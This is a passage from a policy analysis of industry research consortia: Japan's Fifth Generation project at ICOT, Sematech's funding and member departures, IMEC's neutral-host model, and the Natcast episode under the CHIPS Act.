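Engineers' loyalty to their employer makes them careful about what they tell competitors' staff, but the employer also depends on that loyalty to benefit from lending them. ICOT did not license its technology as commercial products, so researchers had to carry what they had learned back to their companies. Tick (1992) reports in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that several instead moved to other companies or to universities, which surprised some employers. At least five of the thirteen section heads and team leaders in ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS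 Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) held university posts in 1995, judging by that year's committee list from AITEC, which funded computer research. Their knowledge stayed in Japan, but that may not have satisfied a company that had hoped to get a parallel-computing expert back.

### What the engineers gained

Tick, an American who spent a year at ICOT, counted the training of a generation of computer scientists among the project's subtler successes. Engineers from rival companies worked together every day and met university researchers in working groups. They had electronic mail, which was uncommon in Japanese companies in the early 1980s, and ICOT encouraged them to publish and speak abroad. An unusually large number earned doctorates from their work, and they learned to manage research groups and deal with ministries. Tick admits that these are opinions unsupported by figures.

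A June 1992 New York Times report, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, credits the project with training hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands. ICOT was too small to have trained thousands itself, so the higher figure would have to include people at its contractors. Haridi and Sundstrom add that engineers who worked on some of ICOT's machines learned to share memory between processors with techniques that successful commercial computers were starting to use.

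Tick wanted Japan to set up a permanent institute that would keep producing these benefits without having to deliver advanced machines by a deadline. But Tick expected little support, because no single university, national laboratory or company would gain enough to campaign for it. The free-rider problem that discourages companies from paying for joint research also discourages them from paying for shared training. The state had solved this problem at ICOT by paying for everything.

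### What ICOT built

The researchers began with a workstation called PSI, which Mitsubishi Electric built and which ran a version of Prolog, the best-known logic programming language. Prolog's designers intended it for computers that do one thing at a time, so it was a poor fit for a parallel machine. Kazunori Ueda of ICOT designed a new language, GHC, that allowed parts of a program to run at once, and the institute made it the core of KL1, the language of its later machines. Furukawa calls GHC the project's most important achievement. But much of ICOT's early research on natural language relied on Prolog, and Haridi and Sundstrom say researchers could not use it effectively after the change.

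ICOT's final machines were parallel inference machines, the largest with 512 processors, about half the planned number, and another with 256. They ran PIMOS, an operating system ICOT wrote from scratch in KL1. According to ICOT, a theorem-proving program ran 220 times faster with 256 processors than with one, so dividing up the work wasted only about a seventh of the machine's capacity. Researchers also wrote programs for legal reasoning, chip design and genetic data analysis.

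### What the evaluators said

On June 3, 1992, ICOT held a closed workshop in a Tokyo hotel where foreign scientists gave their opinions of the project. Fuchi chaired it, although they were judging his work. Shapiro, one of the ten speakers, compared the event to psychological warfare against the two MITI officials in the room. He called the speakers the "Logic Programming Mafia" because they all praised the project and urged the ministry to keep ICOT open. Shapiro was also connected to the project, having designed one of the languages that led to GHC. Since most of these evaluators wanted the project to look good, their criticisms deserve more weight than their praise.

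Haridi and Sundstrom congratulated ICOT on delivering nearly everything it had promised ten years earlier, and particularly admired the programming language GHC and the operating system PIMOS. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, judged the project an outstanding success, but he had shared Fuchi's ideas about logic since 1979.

Michard came from a different field and was less impressed by the applications. Michard's *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project* (1992) objects that researchers elsewhere had done similar things on ordinary computers, so the demonstrations did not show what ICOT's system added. Shapiro thought the applications proved the approach practical but did not prove it superior, partly because ICOT's own staff had written them in an artificial setting. Shapiro argued that people who need an application should develop it. As a test, Gallaire proposed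 writing a payroll system and comparing the time and money it took with those needed for a conventional one.

Most speakers thought the hardware would matter less in the long run than the software, and some called the investment in hardware a mistake. When the project began, AI researchers around the world were turning to specialised machines. From about 1985 the industry moved towards general-purpose processors, which kept getting faster. Bibel, who still expected specialised hardware to have advantages, conceded that ordinary computers could overtake a specialised machine before it was ready. For example, a machine designed to be five times as fast as the ordinary computers of the day might take four years to build. If ordinary computers become four times as fast every three years, they will be more than six times as fast by then.

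ICOT's hardware also kept people from using its software. MITI offered the programs free to anyone in 1992, but the large ones needed one of the institute's own machines. ICOT's version of KL1 for ordinary Unix workstations was suitable for learning the language but could not run them. The institute had earlier placed some of its machines with outside research groups, which made little use of them. As a result, ICOT missed years of bug reports and suggestions from other researchers. Haridi and Sundstrom thought MITI should have released the software sooner. After the main project ended, a two-year follow-on project adapted the software for Unix computers.

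### Why no product followed

One explanation is that ICOT chose the wrong technology. The evidence is strong for its hardware, which even sympathetic evaluators thought had been a poor investment, but weaker for logic programming, because hardly anyone outside ICOT had the chance to try the system on a real problem. Still, Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993), in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, attribute the companies' disenchantment to the lack of applications that customers found effective and to ICOT's reliance on a language outside the mainstream. Feigenbaum had earlier co-written a book predicting that the project would largely succeed, which makes this judgment harder to dismiss.

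Another explanation is that the companies were never committed. Hitachi's president agreed to serve as the venture's president, but Cusumano found that only Mitsubishi Electric, which had the contract to build the hardware, seemed enthusiastic. The research was risky and far from any product. Common targets and a shared laboratory also made it hard for a company to divert the money to its own projects or get ahead of the others in using the results. Gallaire was disappointed that the manufacturers had not used the technology in their own computers, and wondered whether ICOT had tried hard enough to win their support.

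Before ICOT had built anything, the companies had already refused to pay, so the failure of its machines cannot have caused their initial reluctance, though it probably made them less interested later. More committed companies might have moved the software onto their own computers in the 1980s, but they could not have stopped general-purpose processors from improving.

Defenders of the project say it never promised products. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) argues that its main purpose was basic research for the international community, that improving Japan's competitiveness was never the goal, and that it succeeded on those terms. Bibel accepted that an economist would have to call it "a total failure" so far, but thought this was the wrong test for basic research. Fuchi complained in 1992 that critics had once called the project too reckless and now blamed it for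 missing its grand goals.

This defence is only partly convincing. It fits the planners' wish for original science and MITI's willingness to pay the whole bill. But according to an article in Creative Computing (1984), the planners had also said that their work would foster creative technology for Japan's own computer industry and give the country bargaining power. Nor did ICOT behave entirely like a basic research institute. Haridi and Sundstrom say it spent most of its last four years building prototypes of technology it had already worked out, and may have missed chances for more fundamental advances. The project's aims explain why nobody had a product ready in 1992, but not why the companies made so little use of the technology. The choice of hardware and the companies' weak commitment explain that better.

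### One approach for everyone

Choosing a direction was much easier for the VLSI project because American companies had already shown what worked. Ray points out that Japan's earlier computer projects could concentrate on one path with little commercial uncertainty, since IBM and others had created the market for it. A joint project on AGI would be at the frontier, as ICOT was, where no one has yet shown what works or created the market. A government that picks a technology early in that position reduces the variety of approaches from which a better one might emerge.

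The loss can be large even if the consortium is good at research. Suppose five companies each try a different approach, and each approach has a 30 percent chance of working. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one company succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. If the five instead combine their efforts on one approach and raise its chance to 50 percent, they are still more likely to fail than they were separately. Real competitors copy each other, so their chances are not independent and the gap would be smaller. Pooling would look better if each approach were too expensive for one company to try properly.

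Rivals may also choose badly because they have to agree. In a software project that MITI started in 1976, seventeen companies wrote programming tools for a language called PL/I. They picked it partly because it seemed neutral between FORTRAN, which engineers used, and COBOL, which dominated business computing. PL/I was too difficult to learn and never became widely accepted, yet the company teams kept to the original plan. Cusumano reports that the project left little more than a few PL/I tools.

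Gallaire, who had also stuck to logic programming at ECRC, nonetheless defended ICOT's decision to do so. Working in several ways on a new technology helps researchers understand it when they know little about it, and ICOT did explore many alternatives within logic programming. A panel of American experts who reviewed its work up to 1987 also thought the narrow focus gave the project a clear direction, but noted that ICOT was not experimenting with neural networks, which today's leading AI models use.

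Haridi and Sundstrom would have limited the risk by funding one stage at a time and setting new goals for each stage based on the results so far and on changes outside the project. ICOT did divide its work into three stages, and it changed its programming language, but it kept to specialised hardware after the industry had begun to abandon it. Japan had a better safeguard in the companies' own laboratories, which went on studying neural networks and other methods that ICOT had left out. The companies' half-hearted commitment to ICOT hurt the project, but it meant that Japanese research did not depend on Fuchi being right. A consortium that replaced its members' own research would not have that protection.

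## Sematech's money, members and departures

In the mid-1980s American chipmakers compared their factories with Japanese ones and found they were behind on almost every measure. Gordon Moore of Intel told the National Research Council that Japanese plants processed two to three times as many wafers as American plants did with the same equipment, and lost far fewer. Most of the American industry lost money in 1986. Its leaders had wanted the government to be only a customer, but Charles Sporck, the head of National Semiconductor, persuaded them to act together and ask for its help. Sporck spent so much time lobbying that he nearly let his own company fail, a former head of Sematech told MIT Technology Review (2011).

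### The case for federal money

According to Webre, the companies at first planned to spend $1.5 billion over six years, with about $600 million of it coming from the federal government. In December 1987 Congress authorised the Defense Department to pay part of the cost. The plan was now for the government to contribute about $100 million a year for five years and for the members to match it. By 1988 Sematech had fourteen members: Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. Only American companies could join. *SEMATECH Revisited* reports that Sematech turned away the Japanese chipmaker NEC in 1988, even though NEC had a factory in the United States.

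The Defense Department paid because the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises it, had said in a 1987 report that the decline of American chipmaking threatened national security. In Webre's account of the reasoning, the United States planned to face the Soviet Union with fewer but more advanced weapons, which needed advanced chips. If the best chips came from abroad, the country would have less freedom in its foreign policy. The department could have paid for its own chip factories, but they would have become useless if the country lost the ability to develop the next generation of chips.

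Webre also pointed out that Sematech could improve American manufacturing but could not make military orders profitable enough for chipmakers to want them. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) expected the consortium to help the military mainly by strengthening the electronics industry as a whole. The Defense Department was therefore paying for a healthier commercial industry in the hope that this would also serve the military.

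### What members paid

Each member paid annual dues of 1 percent of its chip revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The maximum was 15 percent of the members' combined $100 million share of the budget.

| Annual chip sales | Dues | Dues as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $1 million | 2.5% |
| $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
| $1.5 billion | $15 million | 1% |
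| $5 billion | $15 million | 0.3% |

The last column also shows roughly how much a member needed to save through Sematech's work, as a share of sales, to recover its contribution. A company with sales of $5 billion broke even if the work cut its costs by 0.3 percent of sales, while one with sales of $40 million needed a cut of 2.5 percent. Sematech defended the formula, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992), by saying that the maximum stopped large companies from dominating. Every member also had one vote on the board and equal access to the results.

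A company that joined late had to pay dues for every year it had missed. For example, a company with dues of $3 million a year that joined at the start of the fifth year would owe $12 million in back dues. The rule discouraged companies from waiting to see whether Sematech succeeded, but it made joining later very expensive. The board agreed in principle to drop the rule after 1992, although no serious applicant had appeared. Moore counted the failure to attract new American members among Sematech's disappointments.

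Federal, state and local governments together could not provide more than half of Sematech's funding. By the end of 1991 the members had contributed $393 million and DARPA $370 million. Five companies told GAO that they had charged part of their Sematech costs to federal contracts, so some of the members' half was also indirectly public money. The amounts they could estimate were small, the largest being $2.4 million over five years.

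### The companies that left

In 1992 GAO asked the members what they had gained. AMD, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Motorola, National Semiconductor and NCR said they were at least breaking even. NCR said new technology had reached its factories 9 to 12 months sooner. AT&T and Texas Instruments said they had broken even or better in 1991, for the first time. Congress was about to decide whether to renew the grant, so these companies had a reason to give favourable answers.

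LSI Logic and Harris told GAO they had not received the returns they expected. Both had joined for help with manufacturing methods that would raise yields and cut costs, and were less interested in Sematech's later work with equipment suppliers. LSI Logic left in 1992 and Harris in 1993, according to Ham and colleagues.

Micron also left in 1992, probably for much the same reason as the other two. Its reasons are less clear because it was the only member that did not answer GAO's questions. Micron made memory chips, and Sematech had cut back its work on them in 1989. Micron rejoined in 2007, but only for a programme to reduce the cost of each wafer and chip. A spokesperson told Semiconductor Digest (2007) that the programme's goals were "better aligned for our business needs".

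NCR dropped off the list because AT&T had bought it. That left ten separate companies, although some accounts say eleven.

Companies that bought a lot of new equipment or used chips in their own computers seem to have gained the most. Horrigan found that when Sematech announced technical results, share prices responded strongly for members that made both chips and larger systems, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but hardly at all for companies that mainly made chips, such as Intel. This fits the departures of LSI Logic and Micron, but not the good returns that AMD and National Semiconductor reported.

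Harris's departure in 1993 complicates the national security argument for the consortium, which the military was helping to fund. In 1991 Harris had sold more integrated circuits to the Defense Department than any other company, about $240 million out of $1.46 billion.

### Why the threat of leaving matters

A company could leave Sematech with two years' notice. It lost its vote and its early access to equipment, but it got its engineers back and kept its factories, customers and whatever it had learned. A company that has merged cannot leave this way, because its factories and staff belong to the combined firm. Its former owners can sell their shares but cannot take a division with them. Only the combined firm can undo the merger, by selling the division or making it a separate company.

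Large members of a consortium have more power than their single vote gives them because they can threaten to leave. If a member that paid the maximum had left Sematech and nobody had made up the difference, the members' share of the budget would have fallen from $100 million to $85 million. Public money could not exceed half the total, so the government's share would have had to fall to $85 million too. Sematech would have lost $30 million a year, or 15 percent of its budget. If a member that paid the minimum had left, the loss would have been only $2 million.

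Several members wavered after foreign companies joined. According to Tech Monitor, Motorola said that Sematech's priorities had changed with the new members. Conexant and Lucent reportedly also had doubts about staying, but Sematech persuaded them to remain. National Semiconductor had left the year before, and Compaq, which had taken over Digital Equipment's membership, was expected to follow. Motorola's chip business, by then a separate company called Freescale, was still a full member in the mid-2000s.

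Managers find it hard to ignore what members want when members can leave. The threat of departures also favours projects that most of the large payers support, so a project that would greatly help two small members is unlikely to survive. Sematech's shift to equipment suppliers suited most of its members, but two of the three that left had wanted something else.

Sematech officials suggested that the government keep funding the consortium until one of its largest members decided it was no longer getting enough in return and left. GAO, which had found that nobody had set criteria for ending the funding, listed this as one option. But a large member might have stayed only for the subsidy, and the departures of smaller companies would not have counted. Each large member could also have threatened to end the subsidy for everyone by leaving.

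### Giving up the federal grant

DARPA wanted to end Sematech's dedicated funding when the five years were over. It proposed $80 million for 1993, after which Sematech would have to compete for money with universities and individual companies. Sematech's officials feared that DARPA would then favour research ten years from use over work that members could apply in two or three. Ten of the twelve remaining members told GAO they were unwilling to pay more to make up for a cut. AT&T said any increase would come out of its own research.

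The federal money continued until 1996, by which time the government and the members had each paid roughly $850 million. The industry then decided not to ask for more, which Moore said surprised people in Washington. Flamm says the funding ended by mutual consent. Ham and colleagues add that American chipmakers had recovered and that Congress had become more sceptical of aid to particular industries, so another extension might have been hard to get anyway.

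| Years | Annual budget | Public money | Private money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–94 | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1995–96 | $180 million | $90 million | $90 million |
| 1997–98 | $160 million | None | $160 million |

Private contributions rose by 60 percent, although most members had said in 1992 that they would not pay more. Part of the increase came from foreign companies, and American chipmakers were more prosperous by then. Even so, companies' warnings about the effects of losing a subsidy deserve some scepticism. *SEMATECH Revisited* treats members' willingness to keep paying as a sign that they found Sematech worthwhile. Their willingness shows that members benefited, but not that taxpayers got good value.

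### Admitting foreign companies

Sematech began working with foreign chipmakers shortly before the federal money ended, but only through a separate subsidiary, I300I, which worked on 300-millimetre wafers. I300I started in late 1995 with a budget of $26 million for 18 months, or about $2 million per member. Its members were six American companies, three European companies, three Korean companies and TSMC of Taiwan. No government required I300I to help American suppliers, and only slightly more than half the machines it had tested by mid-1998 came from American firms.

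Samsung and LG left I300I at the end of 1997, during the Asian financial crisis. An I300I executive told Semiconductor Digest that they would have stayed if they had not been short of money. But Samsung kept its place in Selete, I300I's Japanese counterpart, so money may not have been the only reason.

In 1998 Sematech set up a larger subsidiary, International Sematech, which also worked on lithography, manufacturing methods and safety. Hyundai, Philips, Siemens, STMicroelectronics and TSMC joined. The subsidiary and its parent merged around the end of 1999. Officials in Washington worried that foreign companies would get know-how that American taxpayers had paid for. Sematech restricted the use of unpublished data from the federally funded years and did not guarantee the new members a licence to its patents. It still had no Japanese members, and Ham and colleagues thought admitting any might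 have been politically impossible.

Sematech later offered two levels of membership. In 2004 it created a manufacturing programme whose members could work on factory costs and methods but had no access to the most advanced research, such as lithography. Micron joined this programme in 2007.

### Albany and the end

After the federal grant ended, Sematech turned to state governments for funding. By the mid-2000s it had facilities in Texas and New York and received large subsidies from both states. It eventually moved its headquarters to Albany, New York.

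In March 2015 Intel confirmed that it had left Sematech, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Semiconductor R&D Crisis?*. Samsung and TSMC also left, and in May the State University of New York Polytechnic Institute absorbed the consortium. A notice in the Federal Register (2015) lists ten more withdrawals, including Qualcomm, Renesas and LSI, which had evidently rejoined. Intel's departure was especially costly because it had been the leading financial supporter, according to SemiWiki's *Rumor that Intel has quit Sematech confirmed by website?*.

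One former member said Sematech fell apart because it went from being paid for and controlled by its members to depending on New York's money, which cost the companies their authority and stalled collaboration. But public money had paid for half of Sematech in its early years without driving most members away. Intel, Samsung and TSMC also stayed in a separate project on 450-millimetre wafers under the same university. If New York's role did the damage, it was probably because members lost control over the research.

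Others pointed to mergers and rising costs, which had left only a few chipmakers at the leading edge. Each was large enough to pay for big projects itself and had fewer competitors to share the cost with. This explains why companies wanted fewer research partners, but not why they left Sematech in particular. Intel, Samsung and TSMC all remained partners of IMEC, so they still found some shared research worth paying for.

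### Did Sematech restore the American chip industry?

By the mid-1990s American chipmakers were ahead of Japanese ones again. Based on Ham and colleagues' figures, American companies sold about $61 billion of integrated circuits in 1995 and Japanese companies about $52 billion. Moore thought there were many reasons for this, but that Sematech had certainly played a part. He called the federal money a very good investment because by the early 2000s Intel was paying more in tax every quarter than the government had spent on Sematech in total. That comparison proves little, because Intel would probably have paid much of this tax without Sematech.

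Better manufacturing is the most direct evidence for Sematech. VLSI Research credited it with helping to reduce Japan's lead in yield.

| | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% | 60% | 67% | 74% | 80% | 84% |
| Japan | 75% | 79% | 81% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Gap in percentage points | 15 | 19 | 14 | 11 | 9 | 9 |

The timing weakens this claim. The gap was widest in 1987, and most of the improvement had come by 1989, when Sematech was making its first complete chips and only beginning to focus on suppliers. American companies must have been improving their factories in other ways.

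According to Reason, Irwin and Klenow give more credit to the weaker dollar, to trade deals with Japan and to a market in which memory chips mattered less. In the main trade deal, signed in 1986, Japan agreed to stop its companies selling chips below cost and to open its market to foreign chips. This helped American companies a year before Sematech existed. But most of them had already abandoned standard memory chips, so higher memory prices came too late to save that business and made it easier for Korean companies to enter. The exchange rate also mattered. By 1992, according to VLSI Research, processing a wafer cost about the same in the United States and Japan, mainly because the yen had risen and labour, land and finance had become more expensive in Japan.

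Intel's move from memory to microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, may have mattered most to the recovery. Intel gave up standard memory in the mid-1980s, and by 1995 it was the world's largest chipmaker, with sales of $13.6 billion. Excluding Intel, American companies' sales were about $47 billion, less than Japan's. Intel's success depended heavily on processor design, which Sematech did not work on. But Intel also had to manufacture its processors well, and it was a Sematech member throughout the recovery.

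Korean competition explains Japan's decline better than it explains America's rise. Samsung, Hyundai and LG together sold $16.2 billion of chips in 1995. When a Korean company took a memory order from a Japanese one, Japan's market share fell, but the American share did not rise. A chart that compares only the United States and Japan can therefore exaggerate the American recovery. Micron also did well in memory after leaving Sematech, and by 1995 it ranked fifteenth in the world.

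The evidence that Sematech helped equipment suppliers is stronger. Motorola had expected to buy most of the equipment for one new factory from foreign companies, but bought almost 80 percent of it from American ones. Intel planned to spend an extra $150 million on American equipment and materials. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* counts better relations between chipmakers and suppliers among Sematech's main achievements. Sematech probably improved American manufacturing and lowered its cost, but the trade agreement, the exchange rate and above all Intel's processors seem to explain more of the recovery in chip sales.

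Sematech may also have sped up the whole industry. Under its roadmap, the interval between chip generations fell from three years to two. Flamm finds that quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell about 40 percent a year from 1991 to 1995 and 62 percent a year over the next four years. He attributes the faster decline partly to stronger competition. Standard memory prices also began falling much faster, and most memory makers were Asian, so the faster pace did not benefit American companies alone.

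### What happened to the national purpose

Helping American suppliers had conflicted with helping American chipmakers even before foreign companies joined. At first, suppliers that took Sematech's money could sell the improved machines only to members for a year. In 1991 Sematech reduced the members' privilege to ordering and receiving the machines first, because American suppliers could not succeed without foreign customers. Japan bought 42 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment that year. Rockwell told GAO that the United States could not catch up unless its suppliers were competitive, but that selling their best machines to Japan would take away much of the American chipmakers' advantage.

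The members were also working with foreign competitors on their own. By 1992 IBM was developing memory chips with Toshiba and Siemens, and Texas Instruments was doing the same with Hitachi. Admitting foreign companies made Sematech more like the industry it served. The Pentagon encouraged the change, according to Flamm. Some of the best equipment and materials now came from abroad, and American chipmakers needed them. In 2005 Panasonic became the first Japanese company to join Sematech's manufacturing programme. NEC followed, about two decades after Sematech had turned it away.

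International membership kept the shared research going, but Sematech could no longer give American companies an advantage over the foreign firms that now helped pay for it. Washington had also lost most of its influence because it no longer had a grant to withhold. Congress returned to the problem in the CHIPS Act of 2022, which provided for a National Semiconductor Technology Center. CSIS suggested that the centre start with roadmap workshops like Sematech's.

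## IMEC and other neutral institutes that rivals share

Intel, Samsung and TSMC stayed partners of IMEC after they left Sematech, although IMEC's founders had not planned to serve foreign chipmakers. The Flemish government launched a programme to build up microelectronics in 1982 and put about $72 million into a new research centre in Leuven. The centre, founded by Leuven professor Roger Van Overstraeten, opened in January 1984 with some 70 employees. Shivakumar (2024) writes in *Imec*, a study for the Washington research group CSIS, that policymakers meant the centre to work with Flemish companies and universities, but the region had too little microelectronics to sustain it. IMEC's managers therefore looked for partners abroad.

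Most large chip research centres are in places with a big chipmaker and tend to support it. Belgium had no such chipmaker, and IMEC's former chief executive, Luc Van den hove, told CSIS that this was probably the main reason for IMEC's success, because no local company could dominate its strategy. In 2008 IMEC refused to join projects under Eureka, a European research initiative, saying they often supported "national champions", though it later joined a few. By then it had attracted the companies it needed. In 2003 Samsung, Intel, Infineon, Philips and STMicroelectronics signed up as core partners, which allowed IMEC to set up a research line for 300-millimetre wafers.

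imec's *Annual and sustainability report 2025* (2026) counts more than 6,500 staff. In the Korean newspaper Busan Ilbo, 김 (2026), in *잘 키운 연구소 imec, 1조 매출 내고 거대 생태계 만들었다*, cites accounts that put IMEC's 2025 income at about 1.22 billion euros. About 846 million euros of it, or 70 percent, came from research contracts with companies and similar sales. Around 600 companies are partners. Most of the remaining 30 percent is presumably public money. In 2023, according to Shivakumar, companies supplied 75 percent of a total of 941 million euros, Flanders 16 percent, the European Union 6 percent and other government programmes 3 percent.

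### One programme, step by step

A company shares research at IMEC by joining an industrial affiliation programme on a particular subject, such as memory or lithography. It pays a fee to join and dues towards the work. In return, IMEC gives it access to "background" knowledge, the patents and know-how IMEC already has on that subject. A contract that imec (2019) used for ICON, a different programme, defines background as necessary information that a party held before the project began. Checking a date is easier than judging whether an idea is generic or close to market.

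The company can then send researchers to Leuven. An IMEC manager told 김 that 850 to 900 of the roughly 7,000 people working there, about one in eight, come from companies and universities and still belong to their home organisations. Most of the others work there long term, so IMEC keeps what it has learned when a visitor goes home, unlike Japan's Fifth Generation institute.

Visitors and IMEC staff work in the same cleanroom. They generally test a single machine, material or group of process steps, not a complete chip, and the technology is two to five years from production. Suppliers often provide machines and materials free because chipmakers who might buy them will try them. ASML, the Dutch company that makes EUV lithography machines, installs an early machine of each generation at IMEC, and IMEC develops the process for using it. About twice a year, IMEC discusses the results with its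 partners and asks them which directions to pursue.

IMEC owns what the programme produces and licenses it to every company that took part. The results also become background for later programmes. Partners can choose how much of the technology to take, but Shivakumar says they negotiate the terms case by case and usually pay, particularly for an exclusive licence. IMEC may also ask for royalties if a product reaches the market.

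### Three levels of rights

Companies can also commission work that they do not share with the whole programme. They sign a bilateral contract with IMEC or a joint development agreement, typically for one or two years, and some of these agreements bring three companies into one team.

Suppose that Alder and Birch make competing chips, and Cedar makes machines that deposit thin films. All three join a three-year programme on a new insulating material. Each pays 3 million euros to enter and 2 million a year, so each gets the results of 27 million euros' worth of research for 9 million. (The companies and the prices are invented.)

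| Project | Who pays | Result | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared programme | Alder, Birch and Cedar | The material works if the film forms below 400 degrees | All three |
| Joint development | Alder and Cedar | A Cedar machine that deposits the film evenly at that temperature | Alder and Cedar |
| Bilateral project | Birch | A way to use the film in Birch's memory chip | Birch |

If a fourth company, Dogwood, joins a follow-on programme, it gets the finding about temperature as background, but not the results of the two private projects. It pays for what is useful in its own field. Sematech, by contrast, charged latecomers dues for every year they had missed. Birch may still benefit from the work Alder and Cedar did together, because Cedar will want to sell it the improved machine. Alder could try to negotiate a head start, as Sematech's members did.

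What staff know is harder to keep separate than patents. An IMEC engineer who has solved a problem for Birch cannot forget the solution when Alder asks about something similar. The companies have to trust the staff to keep quiet, and IMEC has a strong reason to make sure they do, since one leak could drive away many partners. IO+'s *Handing the baton at imec* (2025) calls integrity essential when competitors develop technology under one roof.

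### What a neutral host makes easier

None of the partners owns IMEC. Shivakumar describes a board with four members from Flemish universities, two from Flemish industry and three chosen by ministries, so Intel and Samsung have no seats by right. IMEC also develops and owns its processes, so it seldom needs one competitor's permission to show them to another, whereas Sematech needed permission from AT&T. The partners still have influence, because researchers from the core partners help review every project twice a year.

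Equipment suppliers are also partners at IMEC, whereas the VLSI project kept them out of its discussions. A company that makes light-sensitive films can test them there on a new ASML machine while chipmakers are still learning how to use it. Van den hove stressed that the films have to be ready when the machine goes into production, because neither can be used without the other.

Companies can also join one IMEC programme without paying for the rest, while Sematech required an all-or-nothing commitment. When Sematech shifted towards helping suppliers, LSI Logic and Harris could only accept the change or leave. At IMEC they could have dropped the equipment work and kept a programme on manufacturing methods, if IMEC offered one. Managers can also tell which programmes companies value by seeing which ones sell. However, early research is hard to sell this way, which is partly why IMEC still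 needs public money.

Companies probably come to IMEC for its equipment as well as its neutrality. IMEC has invested more than $5 billion in its research line, and a chipmaker might accept a less neutral host to use equipment like that. But IMEC could hardly have paid for the line without customers from several countries, many of whom might have stayed away from a laboratory that a competitor controlled.

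### Large partners, foreign rules and local taxpayers

IMEC has six hundred partners, but only a few companies can still afford to make the most advanced chips. IMEC's new pilot line for chips below 2 nanometres will cost 2.5 billion euros, of which industry is to pay 1.1 billion. A spokeswoman told Computable, a Belgian technology magazine, that ASML was contributing "a significant amount". If ASML or a leading chipmaker withdrew, IMEC would lose technology as well as money.

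Large customers can change an institute's plans even if they have no vote. In 2012 the Flemish government said it would help pay for cleanrooms for 450-millimetre wafers, at an estimated cost of 100 million euros. The chip industry never agreed to switch to the larger size, and IMEC expanded its 300-millimetre facility instead.

IMEC is also more neutral between companies than between countries. Van den hove has called it the "Switzerland of semiconductors", but he told CSIS in 2024 that it voluntarily followed American export controls, which were stricter than Europe's, and had drastically reduced its work with China. IMEC depends on American partners and technology, so refusing would have been hard. Its ties to governments have since grown. In October 2026 it signed a five-year agreement with Belgium's Defence Ministry to develop military and dual-use technology, according to The Brussels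 Times' *Belgian defence sector signs 'historic' agreement with domestic tech research centre* (2026). Telecompaper's *Imec sets up Hokkaido base for semiconductor, photonics research* reports that IMEC, whose partners include Rapidus, is also setting up a centre in Hokkaido with support from Japan's industry ministry.

Flemish taxpayers help pay for research that Intel, Samsung and TSMC use in factories elsewhere. Critics of similar plans in other countries say such subsidies do little for the local economy. Shivakumar answers with a 2020 analysis, which found that each euro from Flanders led to 7 euros of added value in Belgium and returned 3.70 euros in taxes. It also found that each million euros supported 23 jobs at IMEC and 67 elsewhere in the country. But companies pay for most of IMEC's work. If the analysis counted all of that work, it attributed to the subsidy benefits that also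 depended on private money. The figures are convincing only if IMEC would have shrunk drastically without the subsidy, which is plausible for its early years but less certain now.

Flanders has gained research jobs, local subcontractors and more than 100 companies that grew out of IMEC's technology, but not a chip manufacturing industry. De Decker and Loiseau (2025), in a policy brief for the Egmont Institute in Brussels, trace the decline of the region's original chip factory, MIETEC, which became BelGaN after several changes of owner and went bankrupt in 2024.

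The public share of the cost of IMEC's new facilities has grown. In 2016, IMEC added a cleanroom that cost more than 1 billion euros. Flanders paid about a tenth of that, and joint research with companies covered most of the rest. For the new pilot line, Flanders and the European Union are paying 1.4 billion of the 2.5 billion euros, or 56 percent. "We know we will get our money back," Jan Jambon, then head of the Flemish government, said in Reuters' *EU and Belgium invest $1.6 billion in chip technology firm Imec*.

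### Albany

The closest American equivalent to IMEC is the Albany NanoTech Complex in New York State, where Sematech ended up. NY CREATES, a non-profit organisation, runs the complex and has announced a $10 billion research centre there, built around one of ASML's newest EUV machines. The president of NY CREATES told Silicon Semiconductor that Albany and IMEC play similar roles but concentrate on different things.

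Albany has the shared equipment, but the United States has large chipmakers of its own, whose interests are harder for an American host to ignore. Albany has also relied heavily on New York's government, as Sematech did in its last years, so it may have to follow the state's priorities even if it treats its customers equally.

### The National Semiconductor Technology Center

Congress required the Commerce Department to set up a National Semiconductor Technology Center as a public-private consortium, and funded it through the CHIPS Act of 2022. Van den hove warned in 2024 that the worst thing the United States could do was start from scratch. Commerce chose a new non-profit, Natcast, to run the centre and awarded it $7.4 billion in agreements signed between November 2023 and January 2025. The department called the last and largest agreement, worth up to $6.3 billion, a "long-term" partnership.

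Natcast registered 200 companies and academic institutions as members, according to GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026). Paying members were to get access to shared equipment, joint research and training. Natcast planned a prototyping facility in Arizona, a design centre and an EUV laboratory at Albany. It awarded NY CREATES $825 million for the Albany laboratory and celebrated its opening on July 14, 2025.

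In August the Department of Commerce (2025), now under the Trump administration, wrote to Natcast that the agreement had no legal force because Natcast's creation had violated federal law. Natcast laid off all its staff and closed in September, and Albany's award was cancelled as a result. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid, but $64.1 million had been spent on leases and other closing costs. The legal objection may not have been the only reason. Commerce officials told GAO that they had changed their approach to fit the administration's priorities, and the department later ended a separate $285 million chip research award on the same grounds.

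In April 2026 Commerce published a new charter under which it will run the centre itself. The charter lists the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation as members, but in May officials said they had not yet contacted any of them. GAO concluded in August that Commerce had lost at least two years of planning by making the change, and Commerce agreed to draw up a detailed plan. By then Commerce had also awarded $900 million from the CHIPS research budget to three individual companies in return for shares. These awards may be good investments, but they do not give competing chipmakers a laboratory to share.

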